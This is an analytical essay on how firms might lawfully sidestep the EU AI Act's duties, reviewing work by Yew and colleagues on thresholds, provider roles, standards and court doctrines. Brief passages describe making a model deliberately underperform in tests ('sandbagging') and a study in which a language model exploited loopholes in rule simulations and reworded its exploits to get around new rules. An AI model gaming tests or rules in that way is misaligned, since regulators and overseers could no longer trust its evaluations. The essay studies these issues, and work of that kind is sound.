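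The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. Staying just below the threshold may therefore only delay these duties, though the delay could last most of a model's commercial life if the Commission is slow. A developer that crosses the threshold and fails to notify the Commission has the duties from the moment it crossed, and may also face a fine.

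### Influencing the test results

A developer could also try to influence the evidence of what its model can do. It could evaluate the model only on benchmarks that make it look unremarkable, which Yew and colleagues call "benchmark shopping". They compare this to "fairwashing", and cite research showing that a program can search systematically for a measure of fairness that justifies a given decision. A developer could also make a model deliberately underperform in tests, which they call "sandbagging".

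So far, poor results have limited legal value. When the European Commission issued its 2025 guidelines, it had not yet set benchmarks for systemic risk, and a provider's duty to notify depended on compute alone. Low scores could help a provider below the compute threshold avoid designation. A provider above the threshold could also use them to argue that its model is an exception, but it has to provide the evidence. The Commission strongly advises including details such as the model's architecture, size and training data, so a few carefully chosen scores are unlikely to be enough. The Commission can also reverse a favourable decision that it based on misleading information.

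Yew and colleagues compare sandbagging to the "defeat devices" that Volkswagen installed in its cars to reduce emissions during testing. But defeat devices fail the paper's first test for avoision, which is that a strategy must comply with the letter of the law. They were evasion, because they were illegal in both the United States and the EU, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. Giving the Commission rigged results would probably be evasion too, since Article 101 allows fines for supplying misleading information. Benchmark shopping is closer to avoision, at least until the Commission asks for the results that the developer left out.

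### Leaving someone else to be the provider

The provider has most of the duties, so firms have a reason to give up or avoid that role. Yew and colleagues describe similar "finger-pointing" under the GDPR. That law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Microsoft argued that a school was the controller and was therefore responsible for giving students information about their data. In October 2025, Austria's data protection authority still found that Microsoft had violated a pupil's right of access.

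Under Article 25 of the AI Act, another firm takes over a provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies the system substantially, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Yew and colleagues argue that the third case rewards providers for being "unimaginative" about how customers will use their products. If a provider states a narrow purpose, a customer is more likely to make such a change and become the provider.

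Suppose a chatbot company excludes grading in all its materials, and a school uses the chatbot to grade essays anyway. The school has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system that it did not build and cannot inspect. Normally the company would have to cooperate and share information, but under Article 25(2) it need not hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair if the company really discourages grading, but if it knows that many schools pay for the chatbot to grade with it, it keeps the revenue and leaves the duties to the customers least able to meet them. Under the Commission's 2026 draft, an authority could object if the company's marketing promoted grading, but it would have a harder case against a company that kept quiet.

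Deployers have the opposite worry, that changing a high-risk system will make them its provider. Yew and colleagues suggest that a deployer might "prompt-tune" a model instead of fine-tuning it, even where the effect is the same, and then argue that it had made no substantial modification. They describe fine-tuning as training the last layer of a neural network, but that is only one variant. Standard fine-tuning adjusts parameters throughout the network, and less computationally demanding methods train small additions to many layers. They also use "prompt-tuning" to mean guiding a model with written instructions, which is ordinary prompting. Prompt-tuning in the technical sense also involves training, but only of a short sequence of numbers placed before the user's text.

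The legal argument is doubtful as well. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The definition does not depend on the technique used to make the change. A new set of prompts that made a hiring system less accurate for older applicants could qualify, while fine-tuning that the provider had planned for would not. Firms and regulators could still disagree about when a change affects compliance, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

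### Modifying a model by less than a third

Companies that modify GPAI models face a different test from the one for "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. The European Commission considers a company the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

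For the model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is 3 × 10^24. If the model has 100 billion parameters, a company would have to train it on another 5 trillion tokens to reach that figure. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, 500 times less. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit. A company that exceeds it has duties only for its own modification, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case the company takes on the systemic-risk duties too.

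A company gains nothing by not knowing how much compute was used to train the original model. If it cannot find out or estimate the amount, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For other models it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because the Commission generally considers a model to be GPAI above 10^23 FLOP. In the example, the limit would fall by a factor of 90.

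The same work can meet one test but not the other. A bank that fine-tunes the GPAI model inside a credit-scoring system it has bought will almost certainly use less than a third of the original compute, so it will not become the model's provider. But it may still have substantially modified the high-risk system, which would make it that system's provider.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap that Yew and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose one developer releases the 9 × 10^24 model, and an independent company trains it further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The resulting model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the first developer stayed below the threshold, and the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so on these figures neither has systemic-risk duties. If the second company were acting on the first developer's behalf, the Commission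 would count all the compute as the developer's own. If the companies are independent, the Commission would have to rely on the one-third rule being only indicative and show that the extra training had significantly changed the model.

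## How would the authors close the gaps, and does red-teaming a law work?

Yew and colleagues end with recommendations for each tier, for lawmakers to take up "if so desired". On scope, they want lawmakers to clarify that the Act still covers AI behind a human or software veneer, and firms that obscure their connection to the EU market. They want technical standards to add criteria that keep each exemption close to its purpose, such as what a developer must release to count as open source. For the consequential categories, they suggest independent risk assessments, standards that steer developers towards meaningful benchmarks, and a method for counting compute when training is decentralised.

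Commission guidelines from 2025 already address some of these gaps. They reject most veneers, set conditions for open-source licences and explain how to count compute. Yew and colleagues also see enforcement as a way to deter avoision. It began in August 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

Independent assessment would change more. For most uses in Annex III, providers carry out their own conformity assessments. Lawmakers explained in Recital 125 that certifiers did not yet have enough experience to do more of them. An outside assessor would make it harder for a firm to misdescribe its own product, but only if the assessor can displease the client without losing business. Yew and Judge (2025) recall in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their bonds, which gave the agencies a strong incentive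 to rate them generously.

### What standards can do

The Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, firms that follow the standard get a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, the first such standard on quality management for high-risk AI, as the Spanish trade site Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A quality management standard sets out how a provider should organise its work, so it doesn't settle whether a product is an AI system or whether a model is open source.

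A standard probably could not settle those questions against a firm. Under Article 40, the presumption concerns the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of GPAI providers. The exemptions are in other articles, and standards are voluntary. If a developer meets the conditions in Article 2(12), a standards committee cannot take the exemption away by adding another condition. Even when lawmakers delegate power to the Commission, Article 290 of the EU's founding treaty lets it change only the "non-essential elements" of a law. A standard could still influence how a regulator or court reads a vague term such as "free and open-source licence", and it could do more on matters of method, such as how to measure compute. But to narrow an exemption with any certainty, lawmakers would have to amend the Act.

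Companies can send experts to the committees that draft standards, so a firm may help write the standard meant to close a loophole it uses. The EU's ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission in November 2026 for more openness about how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

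### The procedure, tried on one repair

Yew and colleagues give no formal protocol for red-teaming a law, but one can reconstruct a procedure from what they do:

1. Find a boundary in the text where a firm's duties change.
2. Propose an organisational or technical manoeuvre that takes the firm across it.
3. Check that the manoeuvre keeps to the letter, defeats the intent and brings some benefit.
4. Draft a repair.
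5. Attack the repair.

The paper stops at the fourth step. Its recommendations are brief, and Yew and colleagues don't test them the way they test the Act. Their proposal to clarify that the Act covers veneered products shows why the last step, testing the recommendations, matters.

In the earlier example, the firm that sells software for ranking job applicants tries to stay outside the Act's definition of an AI system. Adding a human reviewer probably fails the first test, because the Commission's guidelines would still treat the product as an AI system. The fixed table of scores with a lookup program is more promising. If the firm grades applicants on ten criteria with five levels each, the model has to score 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible profiles to fill the table. Any bias in the model carries over into the table, so the manoeuvre works against the Act's aim of protecting people's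 rights. The firm avoids compliance costs, but its product can no longer analyse free text, and it cannot add many criteria because fifteen would require about 30 billion rows.

A repair has to cover this table without covering most of the world's software. Here are three attempts, each with the result of attacking it:

| Draft repair: a product is an AI system if... | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
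| any part of it derives from the output of AI | It covers a payroll program that a programmer wrote with an AI assistant, and a library catalogue with AI-suggested subject headings |
| it passes on the output of AI while in use | It spares the payroll program, but the table of scores escapes because the AI finished its work before the sale |
| the output of AI, whenever generated, materially influences its decisions about people | It covers the table and spares the payroll program, but it misses a veneered product that controls a power grid, and everyone will argue about "materially" |

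The third draft is the best of these. Like the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, it considers whether an output materially influences a decision. But people would then argue about how much influence is material instead of what AI is. A firm could add a few hand-written rules to its product and claim that those rules mostly determine the result. An official who wanted to stretch the law could apply it to a manager's spreadsheet because a chatbot had suggested one of the weights.

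In a footnote, Yew and colleagues mention the more drastic option of turning the Act into an "Algorithms Act" or "Software Act" that explicitly covers conventional software, though they doubt the public would support it. This would make veneers pointless, since a firm would gain nothing by arguing that its product is not AI. The change would be less sweeping than it sounds if lawmakers kept the list of high-risk uses, because a payroll program is not on that list. The added burden would fall on firms that use simple, hand-written rules for admissions or credit, and lawmakers would have to decide whether those rules are dangerous enough to justify that burden.

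### Attacking repairs by machine

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what happens when loopholes are repeatedly exploited and closed. They took 32 real sets of rules, such as the conditions of airline tickets, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a language model to maximize its score in simulations of the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched about 61% of the removed amendments. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it. The researchers continued this for 100 rounds in five of the simulations, and new loopholes appeared throughout. Many of the new rules described what an exploit looked like but didn't block its mechanism, so the model changed its wording and kept using the same exploit.

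The 61% figure is weak evidence of how well a machine would red-team a new law, because the model may have read about these well-known loopholes during its original training, and another language model both ran the simulation and judged the matches. The finding about repairs is more useful here because it also applies to the second draft in the table above. That draft forbids one visible arrangement, running AI behind ordinary software, so a firm can get the same effect by running the AI earlier.

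Other researchers have tried to automate the search for flaws. For *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) asked lawyers to plant serious errors in real statutes, then gave the altered texts to six AI models. The best model found the errors 10% of the time, but the models are well over a year old, so the score is a poor guide to what AI can do today. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that a model found an apparently novel way to reduce US tax. *Penumbra* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a method that might help find boundaries. Rhodes edits an AI agent's answer a few words at a time until two AI evaluators change their verdict on whether it breaks a professional rule, and treats a split between them as a sign that the rule may be unclear. He tested only rules he had written himself, with no human judges, and nobody has yet shown that the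 method works on a statute.

### Courts may not stop at the letter

Some avoision may turn out to be illegal, because EU courts look beyond a law's wording when they interpret it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the common methods of interpretation as the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. It also takes account of *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be interpreted so that it has practical effect.

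A court can narrow a gap in a law, as happened with genetically modified crops, which Yew and colleagues use as their precedent for escaping a law's scope. In *Confédération paysanne* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice considered an exemption for crops produced by mutagenesis, which includes the use of radiation and chemicals. Read literally, the exemption seemed to cover newer gene-editing methods too. The court limited it to methods with a long safety record, relying partly on a recital. Seed producers who had used the older techniques kept their exemption, but firms with newer techniques could not claim it.

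EU law also has a doctrine against abuse of rights. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company exported starch products to Switzerland and claimed an EU export subsidy, and the goods then came straight back. The company had met the formal conditions, but the court held that a firm can still lose such an advantage if the purpose of the rules has not been achieved and the firm created the conditions artificially in order to gain the advantage. In *Halifax* (2006), the court applied similar reasoning to a bank that routed building work through subsidiaries to recover more value-added tax. It added that the prohibition on abuse does not apply where the activity may have some explanation other than the tax advantage.

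A regulator might try to use this doctrine against the firm that sells one copy of its ranking software in November 2027 to keep later copies outside the high-risk rules. The sale would look as artificial as the starch's trip to Switzerland if the customer never installed the software, but daily use would give the firm an ordinary commercial explanation. The firm could also repeat that lawmakers chose to make the first unit decisive.

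The doctrine therefore weakens the first of the paper's three tests, since a firm can satisfy the letter of the Act and still lose. Red-teaming is still necessary, though, because most leading cases concern taxes and subsidies, and it is unsettled how far the doctrine applies to a product safety law. The court also said in both *Emsland-Stärke* and *Halifax* that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A regulator might be able to deny a firm an exemption it had abused, but would find it harder to fine the firm for relying on it.

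Courts are slow, too. Emsland-Stärke shipped its goods in 1987, thirteen years before the ruling. The LessWrong post *can we rely on law* says that legal systems have ways of dealing with loopholes but may be too slow for AI, although its author is optimistic that they can cope. Lawmakers who find a gap beforehand can close it without waiting for a court.

### Loopholes worth keeping, and missing evidence

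Yew and colleagues accept that loopholes may be an inherent feature of written law and that some produce useful innovation. For example, a model that a developer distils to stay below the compute threshold may also be cheaper to run, which helps the small companies that the Act is meant to support. The three tests would still classify this as avoision if the model were as risky as one above the threshold, because they only check for a conflict with some purpose of the Act. Someone must still weigh the harm against the benefit before closing a loophole, and Yew and colleagues leave that to lawmakers with the phrase "if so desired".

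A sceptic could also object that the paper documents very little actual avoision of the Act. Security testers also look for weaknesses that nobody has used yet, but they can usually run an attack to see whether it works. Yew and colleagues could only argue that a strategy might succeed, and a precedent from American car regulation is weak evidence of how often European software firms will try something similar. Their list is a reasonable guide to what regulators should look for, but it gives them little help in deciding what to look for first.

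### Changing the law instead of avoiding it

The taxonomy leaves out lobbying and standard-setting, which Yew and colleagues call "avoision-adjacent". This keeps the paper manageable, because they can treat the Act's text as fixed and ask what a firm might do with it. But in 2026 lawmakers changed the text to postpone the high-risk rules, and every provider of high-risk systems gained extra time without having to disguise or redesign anything.

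The delay alone is no evidence that lobbying caused it, but it shows how much a red team can miss if it looks only at the law's text. A veneer might free one product from the high-risk duties, with some legal risk, but the postponement freed all such products for a year or more without that risk. The delay also makes leaving out standard-setting look like a more serious omission, because Yew and colleagues rely on standards to close many of the gaps, and the duties were postponed when the standards were late. A fuller exercise would cover who gains from a delay at each body that has to act before a duty can start.

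Yew took up part of this subject with Brian Judge of the University of California, Berkeley. They borrow a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 between mechanisms of avoidance, which reduce what an existing law costs a firm, and mechanisms of change, which influence what the law will be. Wu thought of change mainly as lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that firms can use technology for both purposes, even when it also gives real protection.

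Their examples of avoidance come mostly from data law. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to use encrypted data to match online ads with purchases in shops. Google said the encryption kept each company from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. Firms can use this kind of argument to claim that privacy law doesn't apply. As an example of change, Yew and Judge cite Anthropic's 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, in which the company advised against legislating too prescriptively too early, partly because AI evaluation was immature.

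In 2021 Google asked EU lawmakers to make clear that the Act didn't cover open-source software, arguing that such software was critical to innovation. The final Act contains an open-source exemption, and Yew and colleagues show how firms might exploit it. Google's request may have contributed to the exemption, but the order of events doesn't prove that it did. The exemption is narrower than the one Google wanted because it doesn't cover high-risk systems. In the same submission, Google argued that privacy-enhancing technologies would make it difficult to comply with the draft's dataset rules, but the final Act has no explicit exemption for these technologies.

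Badhe's *LegalSim* (2025) points to litigation as another route that the taxonomy doesn't cover. In his simulation, AI agents playing plaintiff and defendant learned to raise their opponent's costs and use up time through moves that were each procedurally valid. A firm that expects to lose an argument about the Act's scope could still gain by prolonging it.

### Games and simulations

In a paper for a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Yew and Demirchyan, in *Red Teaming the Law*, describe the alignment of a regulation's text with its goals as a zero-sum game with several players. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Applied to a law in the simplest way, this would mean that lawmakers choose the wording whose worst exploit does the least damage:

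minimise over texts t [ maximise over conduct c of D(t, c) ]

Here D is the damage to the law's goals when a firm responds to text t with conduct c. The formula captures the fifth step of the procedure well, because it measures a repair by the most damaging attack that remains. The zero-sum assumption fits less well, because a firm that saves €10,000 on paperwork for a harmless product does not do €10,000 of damage to the public. The saving may even count as a success, since the Act also aims to support innovation. Yew and Demirchyan call their work early-stage.

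He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, built a simulation to ask whether clearer rules make gaming easier. Each simulated market has 80 firms, which choose among seven strategies ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Over 240 periods they learn which strategies pay and copy successful competitors. He ran each of five regulatory regimes 30 times and averaged the last 30% of each run. His main measure is the share of firms whose conduct is just inside the legal limit:

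B = (1/N) × (number of firms with 0 ≤ θ − r ≤ 0.045)

N is the number of firms, r is how risky a firm's conduct is, and θ is the legal limit, which starts at 0.58. At that limit, a firm counts if its risk is between 0.535 and 0.58.

| Regime | Share of firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous rules, never updated | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable rules, never updated | 0.411 | 0.202 |
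| Machine-readable rules, updated when harm or clustering rises | 0.409 | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable rules, with a regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.183 |
| Machine-readable rules with anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.177 |

Clearer rules brought more firms up to the limit and increased harm. Updating the rules reduced harm a little but had no reliable effect on clustering. The anti-gaming design, which combined partly random audits with a check on actual harm, did better without raising the expected number of audits. Most of the reduction in harm came from the check. When He removed the check in a smaller set of runs, harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179. Even with both measures, the machine-readable rules did no better than the ambiguous ones on clustering or harm, though slightly fewer firms broke the law outright.

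The data are synthetic, and He chose the costs and harms of each strategy, making conduct near the limit cheaper and more harmful than careful compliance. Given those assumptions, it isn't surprising that firms move towards the limit when they can see it clearly. The clustering result for the anti-gaming design also depends on how "near" is defined, and it disappears when He widens the band from 0.045 to 0.080. The simulation leaves out courts and lobbying. It shows that a mechanism is possible but doesn't estimate how real firms behave.

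Yew and colleagues recommend a precise standard for counting compute. This would remove an excuse for firms that exceed 10^25 FLOP, but it would also let every other developer see how close to the threshold it can safely go. The Act's nearest equivalent to He's check on harm is the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. Under He's proposal, such checks would trigger a review, with notice and reasons, and would not make a firm automatically liable unless the law explicitly allowed it.
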